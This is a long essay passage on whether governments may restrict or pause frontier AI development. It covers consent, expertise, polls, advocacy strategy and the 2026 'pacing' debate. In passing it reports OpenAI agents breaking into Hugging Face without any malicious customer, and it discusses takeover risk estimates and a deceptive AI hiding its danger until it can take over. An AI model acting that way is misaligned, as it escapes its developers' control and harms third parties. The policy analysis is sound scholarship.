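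Some people will dispute anything, so disagreement alone does not show that reasonable people can reject a belief. The tournament is better evidence of reasonable disagreement than an opinion poll, because its participants knew the subject and had heard the other side. But it also suggests that reasonable people can reject the view that the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute leaves governments room to act. It contrasts requiring licences to develop AI with spending more on defences against it. Only licensing restricts anyone's freedom in the relevant sense, so only licensing has to meet the full standard of justification. They report that many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 did so mainly because they thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on reasons that convinced only people who already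 shared the bill's assumptions.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation. Thompson didn't define the word, so they give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that anyone has demonstrated.
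- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on its developer and honest users, as well as on the criminals who would misuse it.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks. Each mark raises the standard of justification the intervention has to meet, but none rules it out. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, regard American export controls on chips as fairly modest and place voluntary testing before release near the bottom of the scale.

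The marks separate policies that people often discuss together:

| Policy | Precautionary? | Burdens people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presidential order against releasing model weights, to stop bioterrorists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A law requiring licences for large training runs, to prevent loss of control | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| A ratified treaty that halts training | Yes | Some, such as researchers whose systems are harmless | No |
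| Public money to protect hospitals from cyberattacks | Restricts nobody | Only as taxpayers | No |

The second mark depends on the threat model. A terrorist who misuses a model is directly responsible for the harm, and the developer made a tool, whereas under loss of control the developer's own system does the harm. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were not working for a malicious customer. The 2026 essay is about misuse, so its objection about burdening the wrong people is much weaker against rules meant to keep developers in control of their own systems.

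Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It proposed a government back door in all encryption, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

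The officials were right that criminals would want encryption, but they underestimated how much everyone else would gain from it. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. But Grace's point about irreversible mistakes applies here, because extinction, unlike the government's error about encryption, could not be undone.

Ordinary lawmaking can also narrow a restriction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions, so it did not burden librarians or chemistry teachers.

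Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think these restrictions were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI doesn't depend on a comparable physical material. They fear that governments trying to control AI could end up deciding what researchers may publish.

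That is mostly an argument about whether a policy would work, and supporters of a hardwired pause would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck. The nuclear case arguably helps their side on the question of authority. Almost everyone agrees that a government may forbid a private company to build atomic bombs, although nobody can calculate the probability of nuclear war to the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor demand for AI. But unlike the power of an atomic bomb, the possibility of a superintelligence that could kill everyone is disputed.

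Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants the government to have extraordinary powers to specify the limits of those powers. For example, would the government have to approve every new model, or stop researchers from moving abroad? MIRI's draft treaty at least gives numerical limits on training runs and chips, but it would also ban some research into algorithms, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

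### People who never consented

Advocates of restriction can make a demand for justification themselves:

1. Companies that build very powerful AI expose everyone to a risk of death.
2. Most of the people exposed have never agreed to it.
3. Nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without a justification that they could accept.
4. A government that permits this work, and protects the companies' property from anyone who tries to stop it, shares responsibility for the risk.
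5. So a government that permits the work must justify doing so.

On this view, a government must also justify inaction. Druzin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds, arguing that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from AI.

The first step relies on the same disputed forecast, but it may not need a high one. If the chance of extinction is 0.38 per cent, the lower of the two tournament medians, the expected number of deaths in a population of 8.2 billion is about 31 million. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to multiplying a guess by an enormous number. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence. The comparison works well against worries about a one-in-a-trillion chance, but a risk of 1 in 260 is far larger, though Narayanan and Kapoor think even this figure may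 be a vast overestimate.

The third step also needs care, because everyone exposes other people to some risk. Drivers might kill a pedestrian, and nobody could drive if they needed the consent of every pedestrian in town. We accept this risk partly because most of us both impose it and benefit from the roads, and because drivers must carry insurance. A few AI companies, by contrast, would be imposing risk on billions of people who pose no comparable risk to them.

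Under liability, the usual liberal way of handling a dispute about risk, a person who thinks an activity is safe may go ahead but must pay if they are wrong. Neither liability nor insurance would help after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to compensate. Liability can still work for smaller disasters, if the damage does not exceed what the company owns.

A pause also raises a problem of consent. If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, the patients who died waiting for it would not have agreed to wait. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which would count in favour of a pause. But a government that enforced a pause would also be forcibly stopping others from trying to save these patients.

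### Does the principle favour permitting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their principle treats the two sides differently. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, they write that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", because high estimates of risk are being used to justify limits on freedom. That makes sense if people may generally do what they like until the state gives them a good reason to stop. But this presumption is strongest for activities that do not endanger others, and people disagree about whether AI does.

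Suppose a quarry company wants to use explosives near a village. Its engineer thinks the danger to the houses is negligible, while the villagers' engineer puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 100. Both are competent and honest. If the council may not act on a forecast that reasonable people reject, the blasting goes ahead despite the villagers' forecast. If the company must first convince every reasonable villager, the blasting has to wait, even though the company thinks it is safe. The principle of public justification cannot be neutral between the two sides unless something else determines whether blasting is allowed while they disagree, and that requires a separate judgement about values.

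Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their 2024 essay that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast that risk. They could withdraw the claim and keep the argument from public justification, which doesn't need it. But the reader also questioned their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Policies should presumably also help if the risk is high. A long halt may not help if the risk is negligible, and spending on defences alone may not help if it is high.

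The principle looks more even-handed if it applies to how governments make decisions rather than to each decision. Citizens who disagree about whether a product is dangerous can all have good reason to accept the authority of an agency that was created by law, publishes its reasons and can be challenged in court. For example, a central bank raises interest rates because of inflation forecasts that economists dispute, and some people lose their jobs as a result. It does so under authority that a legislature granted and could revoke.

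Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical device off the market even if the manufacturer has respectable experts who think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the agency's supervision of medical devices as an example of strong safety regulation, and write that governments "can and must" regulate new uses of AI where the consequences are serious.

A manufacturer and a regulator may disagree about a medical device, but they mostly agree that clinical trials are the way to find out who is right. No trial would settle how likely AI is to cause extinction. Perhaps the state may act on a forecast that reasonable citizens dispute, provided they agree on what kind of evidence would count. This standard is more plausible than requiring agreement on the forecast itself, but the case for halting AI development still has difficulty meeting it.

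Governments have occasionally agreed to restraint without a shared test. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. But the convention bound only states that chose to join, and it did not close down an industry, so it is a weak precedent for restricting companies that object.

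### Should experts set humanity's risk policy?

A fair procedure also has to include the right people. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the study of existential risk gives too much influence to a small group with unusual values. Both worked at university centres devoted to this field, one in Oxford and the other in Cambridge.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the aim of maximising total well-being, the hope that people will become something more than human, and the belief that the far future matters most. Under Bostrom's influential definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it failed to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction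 in a nuclear war would. Few people would agree. An expert who advises a government to reduce "existential risk" in this sense is also recommending a goal for civilisation.

Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act broadly underpins its present surveillance network. The danger of sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This finding is suggestive, but governments may also use more of these powers when a disaster is worse in ways the study did not measure.

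Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them, because those citizens will bear the risk. Their position is close to the consent argument, but it requires collective approval instead of agreement from each person.

Someone could accept everything they say about small groups of experts and still vote for a pause. In fact, they complain that experts have dismissed bans and moratoriums as unrealistic without showing why, while taking worldwide surveillance seriously.

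*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that concentrating on extinction gives an "illusion of neutrality", because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad and so the subject seems to be above politics. But calculations of expected value can easily include trillions of future people and have no obvious way to include human dignity or the violation of a right. Moral views based on rights then lose influence because they are hard to quantify, which does not make them wrong. The paper also objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable leaves citizens to discuss how to align it, when they should be asking what kinds of AI they want.

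Both criticisms are fair against someone who derives policy from the value of the far future. They have less force against Jones, whose case for spending more on safety works even without counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that AI companies like to discuss long-term risks because these do not threaten profits. Whatever the companies' motives, MIRI's remedy would threaten profits, because it would close down much of their business. MIRI also agrees that superintelligence is not inevitable.

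People who defend relying on experts usually argue that majorities can misjudge technical dangers. Many complain, for example, that the public is far too afraid of genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Cremer and Kemp take this fear as a sign that ordinary people care about catastrophes, but it may also show that they worry about the wrong ones. If nuclear plants are as safe as most engineers believe, opposition to them has probably kept some dirtier power stations open.

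Cremer and Kemp reply that diverse groups often solve problems better than more expert but similar ones. A simple model of voting shows when having more voters helps. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each person's chance is 45 per cent. The votes also have to be independent, which they will not be if most people get their idea of AI from the same films. But experts may share mistakes too, especially if they entered the field because they already feared AI.

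A majority's technical errors matter less if its job is to decide how much risk is worth taking. An assembly could hear evidence from experts who disagree, then say what it would give up to reduce the danger, but it would still have to decide which experts to believe.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for such an assembly, but they suggest that the public is not eager for faster progress. In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an October AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent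 "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

Those questions are fairly neutral, because they do not mention a danger or recommend a remedy. They also measure a general attitude rather than support for a policy. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because it threatens their job, as a truck driver told AP reporters, without supporting a treaty on superintelligence. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers.

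Other poll questions make caution more attractive. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of the 2,123 adults in a May 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The other 23 per cent favoured rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Hardly anyone is against getting things right, and the wording presents going slowly as the way to do it. A Fox News poll included a better argument for rapid progress, the need to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters still preferred a "careful approach" that would manage the risks, but people can support that without wanting to slow down.

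Support for a pause also depends on what people think it means. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone could hold both views if they expect the proof of safety to take a year. If it took 30 years, or never came, the pause would stop development, and the Institute's survey does not show how many people would still support it.

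Most Americans want somebody to be careful with AI, but the polls show no majority for putting any particular authority in charge. Fox News found voters divided among the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with only 11 per cent choosing the president. In the Future of Life Institute survey, the most popular choices to decide on AI development were scientific bodies and national regulators, with technology companies fourth.

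A large and lasting majority can still justify substantial restrictions. If most voters wanted a slowdown and their representatives passed it into law, it would be hard to call it the project of a small elite. Public opinion is also direct evidence about values, such as how much economic growth people would give up for safety, provided that pollsters ask about that tradeoff.

Majority support cannot show that the danger is real, because 64 per cent of adults have not studied how AI systems fail. It also does not satisfy the principle of public justification, which exists partly to protect minorities from majorities. A developer who reasonably rejects the forecast has no more reason to accept it after losing a vote, but may have good reason to accept the authority of a fairly made law.

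The consent argument limits majorities in the same way. If opinion changed and 64 per cent of Americans wanted companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible, the other 36 per cent would still not have agreed to the risk, and nor would anyone in the rest of the world.

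## Should political feasibility change what is recommended?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a slowdown until 2040 and assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group recommends this plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict that anyone will follow it. Someone could agree that the plan would work and that both governments have the authority to carry it out, yet still think campaigning for it is a waste of effort.

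Arguments about feasibility often run three questions together:

1. Which policy would be best if governments adopted it and kept to it?
2. Which policies would governments actually adopt?
3. Which policy is it wise to advocate?

A doctor whose patient smokes 40 cigarettes a day faces the same questions. Stopping would be best, but he may be willing only to cut down. Whether she should still urge him to stop depends on how he would react. He might no longer listen to her, or he might cut down to ten a day when he would otherwise have stayed at 40. His refusal to stop does not show that smoking is safe, just as a government's refusal to halt AI development does not show that a halt would be a mistake.

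An example with invented numbers shows how the best policy and the best campaign can differ. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and a disclosure law would cut it by 1 point. A campaign could make the halt 2 points likelier or the disclosure law 30 points likelier:

| Campaign | Expected cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| For the disclosure law | 0.30 points |
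| For the halt, with no side effects | 0.20 points |
| For the halt, with a 10% chance of causing a botched law that adds 1 point of risk | 0.10 points |
| For the halt, which also makes the disclosure law 15 points likelier | 0.35 points |

The halt is the better policy in every case, but campaigning for it is the better choice only in the last one. Much of the dispute about advocacy is over whether bold demands tend to produce botched laws or make modest laws easier to pass.

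The AI Futures Project also distinguishes the best rule from one that governments are ready for. Its best guess at the ideal rule is a limit on the risk each company may create, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month, which independent assessors would enforce. (A company that stayed at that limit would run a risk of about 11 per cent a year.) But the group thinks this rule needs more preparation than simpler ones and may be difficult to run competently.

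### How a safety movement can do harm

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that people in AI safety need different habits now that they have real influence. From about 2005 to 2013 they mostly developed ideas, then they founded organisations and raised money, and in recent years they have helped to shape laws and international summits. Taking wild risks with AI regulation could do enormous harm, whereas a founder who takes such risks with a start-up can at worst bankrupt it. Ngo therefore wants more "sociopolitical thinking", meaning the study of forces that shape whole societies over decades, such as the growth of bureaucracy. He also thinks that people working on this scale need good character, because politics has few clear boundaries by which they can tell that they have gone wrong.

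Ngo warns that AI safety advocates could do damage similar to what he attributes to environmentalists. He claims that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, that environmental law now obstructs clean energy, and that the blocking of golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, was a catastrophe. He fears that restricting open models may slow research into how AI systems work internally, and that centralising power over AI may make it easier for an AI system to take over. He tells listeners to discount his claims by about a fifth, and he credits environmentalists with bringing money into solar power.

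Ngo's claim about climate change deserves much more skepticism. People were burning fossil fuels on a vast scale long before anyone protested against a reactor, and high costs also held nuclear power back. His list of failures also leaves out successes such as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. It restricted an industry worldwide before scientists had settled every question.

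The analogy shows that a well-meaning movement can do great harm, but not which AI proposals resemble the opposition to nuclear power and which resemble the ozone treaty. Opponents of nuclear power could have caught their mistake by comparing reactors with the coal plants that would run instead, which suggests a remedy that has little to do with politics.

### When AI becomes an election issue

Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, expects public alarm about AI to follow whatever politics is already dominant. Voters cannot easily see what AI is doing, because its benefits spread thinly across the economy and some of its worst risks may give little warning. If unemployment rises, many people will blame AI whether or not AI caused it. Politicians will also fit AI into campaigns they were already running. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing opponent of corporate power, came to advocate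 a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, began to criticize AI companies.

Leicht thinks such allies bring political force but make policy less precise. He considers the AI bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez so badly designed that even its would-be supporters defend it only as a way to send a message. He thinks precision matters most in treaties and in rules for the most advanced models, where a second-best version may do more harm than good. He would keep those subjects away from public attention while officials and companies look for a compromise. He expects a public fight over jobs anyway, so there he would have experts prepare good proposals before politicians look for them.

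Leicht's *The Flood* gives an example of what can be lost through broad alliances. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into a stronger federal law and increased funding for the federal centre that sets AI standards. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted.

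Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the bill's safety measures and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. According to Leicht, the groups opposed the draft because they expected a better deal later, as public concern grew, and because they had allied with labour unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never have given up state laws in exchange for rules on advanced AI.

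Leicht admits he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He also considers the groups' strategy reasonable. The main lesson of the episode is that an alliance built to block a bad law may be unable to support a good one. Leicht worries that politicians who want to try other compromises will now expect attack ads too.

Leicht's advice to keep quiet conflicts with the argument that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it, an objection he says troubles him deeply. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the results. But voters will struggle to judge representatives on a subject those representatives have deliberately kept out of elections. He acknowledges that someone who thinks doom is very likely might accept the volatility, because quiet compromise would not save them.

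### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares gives almost the opposite advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest said only that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping humanity out, and thought the process could start within three years.

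Soares also draws on California's SB 1047, which by his account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to describe the threat of extinction openly and ask for much stronger rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noticed that national politicians talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he thinks a modest bill encouraged this view, because someone who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for an annual report.

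He concedes that the veto fits both explanations, and finds better evidence in the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for a treaty that would shut down an industry.

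One critic adds that speakers should not present a belief as obvious when it is not obvious to their audience. Soares would probably accept part of this, since he asks for courage in what people say and agrees that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

Advocates can speak plainly about the danger and still back small measures. They can tell a minister, "We think the world needs a halt, and this disclosure law would be a useful first step." Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals governments already have. For example, a government might fund AI-assisted vaccine research to support economic growth and also gain some protection against engineered diseases. She insists that the benefit to the government's existing goals must be genuine, and that advocates should not promote safety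 measures under false pretences.

Whittlestone also advises preparing policies for a time when governments become more interested. Their interest can change quickly. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, but at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

### How much could political will achieve?

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argues in the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that advocates should treat political will as something they can change. The CeSIA head says from experience that many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, so their inaction does not show that they have considered the danger and rejected it. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, only one used the word "takeover", although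 about 7 per cent raised some concern about loss of control. In Canada, a single campaigner helped to form a cross-party group of members of parliament and bring about hearings on superintelligence.

The author warns readers to discount the argument, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy for a living. Some of the essay's evidence also suggests that minds change slowly. In one study of doorstep persuasion, a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which might make a firm opponent slightly less opposed. The author concludes that officials need to hear the case many times from different people, but the result could also mean that political will takes a lot of work to create.

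To show what more political will might achieve, the essay reports estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt's plans vary with how seriously the world takes the danger. Plan D is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, and Plans B and C lie in between. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent, even if the plan is close to ideal.

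These figures are Greenblatt's personal judgements, and one revision nearly tripled the lower one. If his newer figures are roughly right, moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 26 percentage points. That is more than three times the reduction needed to justify a ten-year delay, like the one in *AI 2040*, for someone who counts only living people and expects AI to end all other deaths. For that person, the delay would need to reduce the risk by at most about 7.6 points.

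His figures are conditional on governments carrying out Plan A and don't include the probability that they will. If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely in a world that would otherwise follow Plan D, it would reduce the risk by about 0.26 percentage points on average. Leicht would add that political will varies in its aims as well as its strength. Voters furious about lost jobs might demand a tax on AI companies or a ban on data centres, but have no interest in a treaty with China.

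### Anthropic's dropped promise

Competition can also make a company abandon a rule it has already adopted. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

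A model with poor safeguards is equally dangerous no matter who is in second place, so the change did not require a new threat model. Anthropic could argue that a pause by one company only lets less careful rivals take the lead and makes nobody safer. If so, the old rule was bad policy even before competition made it inconvenient. A less generous reading is that the company still thought a pause would reduce the risk but was no longer willing to accept what it would lose by pausing. We cannot tell from the text of the rule which reading is right, because both lead to the same exception.

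If every company adopted the same exception, each would pause only if it was well ahead. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, none would pause despite the threat, and each could truthfully blame the others. Scher and colleagues describe this collective action problem, which gives governments a reason to impose a common rule.

### The slowdown dispute of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the two leading AI companies began to ask for something like a common rule. The July letter from AI company employees had already raised the idea of "pacing" AI research. One signatory, Dean Ball, is a policy analyst who generally favours light regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. MIRI's treaty would forbid most of that progress for decades. Many people signed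 the letter partly because the word "pace" did not require them to agree on a speed.

Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

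He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

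Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. President Trump also refused one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

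Later in September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed a voluntary White House accord. It covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. These measures may make companies more careful, but they do not in themselves slow anyone down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the public should trust Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that stop others from catching up. That interest is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it does not show that the danger Amodei described is imaginary. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

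On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model in January instead of November. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if the safeguards were not ready.

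He also asked for laws that would let regulators block the training of dangerous models. Another proposal was for companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic would try a 14-day version.

### Which predictions held up?

Anthropic delayed its training run voluntarily, which counts against the claim that a leading company would never slow down unless forced to. Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence that investors approve of caution, particularly as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption.

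The delay is also short. Amodei thought a "year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Mathur reports that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay uses up at most about a quarter of that lead. The delay is consistent with the February revision, which left a company with a large lead free to pause, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if a pause meant falling behind.

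Sceptics about international agreements did better. The American president rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media treated it as a weapon against China, much as those sceptics would have predicted. The White House accord fits the view that governments accept modest requests and refuse ambitious ones. But it also fits Soares's view, because the government might not have agreed even to auditors if prominent people had not been demanding much more. In terms of the invented example, nobody knows whether the bold campaign failed or made the modest measure more likely, because nobody knows what would have happened in September if Amodei had kept quiet.

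Leicht's prediction that alarm would attach to existing politics was partly right. Trump saw the proposal as a question of winning a race, and the Global Times saw it as a question of American power. Neither response addresses how AI systems might escape control. But the attention did not make every proposal crude, since Amodei's plan for evaluators and waiting periods is fairly precise and he set it out while AI safety was in the headlines. There is also some support for Soares, because the alarm of 2026 began largely with AI researchers and a real security breach, and Alberto credits the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with making safety concerns mainstream.

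The campaign for the November midterms better supports Leicht's worries about money. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the Public First network backed Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, while a rival group, Leading the Future, spent heavily to stop him. Leicht writes that even $19 million could not win Bores the nomination. It went to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety. The result still frightened politicians, and Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI.

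The head of CeSIA had predicted that a dramatic incident would change few minds unless people already understood what it meant. The Hugging Face attack fits this fairly well, since it helped persuade Amodei, who had worried about AI for years, but not Trump. Governments may respond faster to harm they suffer themselves. After an apparently AI-aided cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", according to Mint. But an attack by criminals using AI is evidence of misuse and does not show how likely loss of control is.

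Amodei still maintains that a complete pause would be both unrealistic and undesirable, which are separate claims. The first is a prediction about what companies and governments will do. It is partly self-fulfilling when it comes from the head of a leading AI company, because his support would make a pause more realistic. The second is that a pause would be a mistake even if everyone kept to it, so getting everyone to agree to one would not refute it.

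Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, traces the second claim to Amodei's belief that careful, well-run companies can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. A few months of careful work may be enough if Amodei is right, but if Mowshowitz is right, a policy that is easy to adopt may leave most of the danger in place.

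### Winning a ban through labour unrest

Some philosophers have looked for a way to make a long ban feasible when arguments alone fail. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, start from a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. They object that a small accident may look like a fixable fault, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI may cause no accident at all until it is powerful enough to take over. They suggest using mass unemployment instead:

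1. Preventing human extinction may require a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research.
2. Governments will not adopt one until large numbers of people demand it.
3. Rapid job losses would anger workers in many countries, and companies could not dismiss them as a technical fault.
4. Labour movements are better than small AI safety groups at organising across borders.
5. So the AI safety community should use unrest over automation to win a ban.

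Using anger about job losses that would happen anyway is ordinary politics, as long as campaigners are honest about their aims. Sterri and Skjelbred go further, suggesting that safety advocates might need to support faster automation for a time and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income. If jobs disappeared gradually, or governments looked after the people who lost them, workers might never unite.

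The argument for this strategy is that AI is so dangerous that even a slightly higher chance of a ban could save many lives. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and the strategy raised the chance of a ban by 2 points. The risk would then fall by 0.2 points, which would save about 16 million lives on average. But Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that sudden unemployment could lead to authoritarian government, raise the risk of war, and give skilled people a motive to misuse AI. If these effects added more than 0.2 points to the risk of extinction, the strategy would on average cause more deaths than it prevented.

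Speeding up automation could also hasten the danger directly. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that mass automation will probably come before AI becomes dangerous, because companies need profitable products to attract the huge investments that powerful models require. But if profits from automation pay for more powerful models, speeding up automation helps fund the systems that the ban is meant to prevent.

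Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious. They defend it as less bad than exploiting accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines. They say people accept this harm largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But their strategy is meant to stop AI before many of those benefits arrive, which undermines the defence. It also works only if displaced workers suffer enough to revolt, whereas a firm that automates a job doesn't need its former workers to suffer.

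Many people would accept serious harm to some if it were the only way to save everyone and were likely to succeed. A convincing threat model could show that everyone is in danger, but this plan would still have to meet the other two conditions. It has not been shown to be the only way, because most American adults already want the government to protect workers from AI, and campaigners could appeal to them without putting anyone out of work. It is also unclear whether it is likely to succeed. Some safety advocates would have to speed up automation while others recruited the workers it harmed, and Sterri and Skjelbred are not sure that the advocates could keep this secret from the public. If a union member discovered that her new allies had lobbied against her income support to make her angrier, she would have little reason to trust them about superintelligence.
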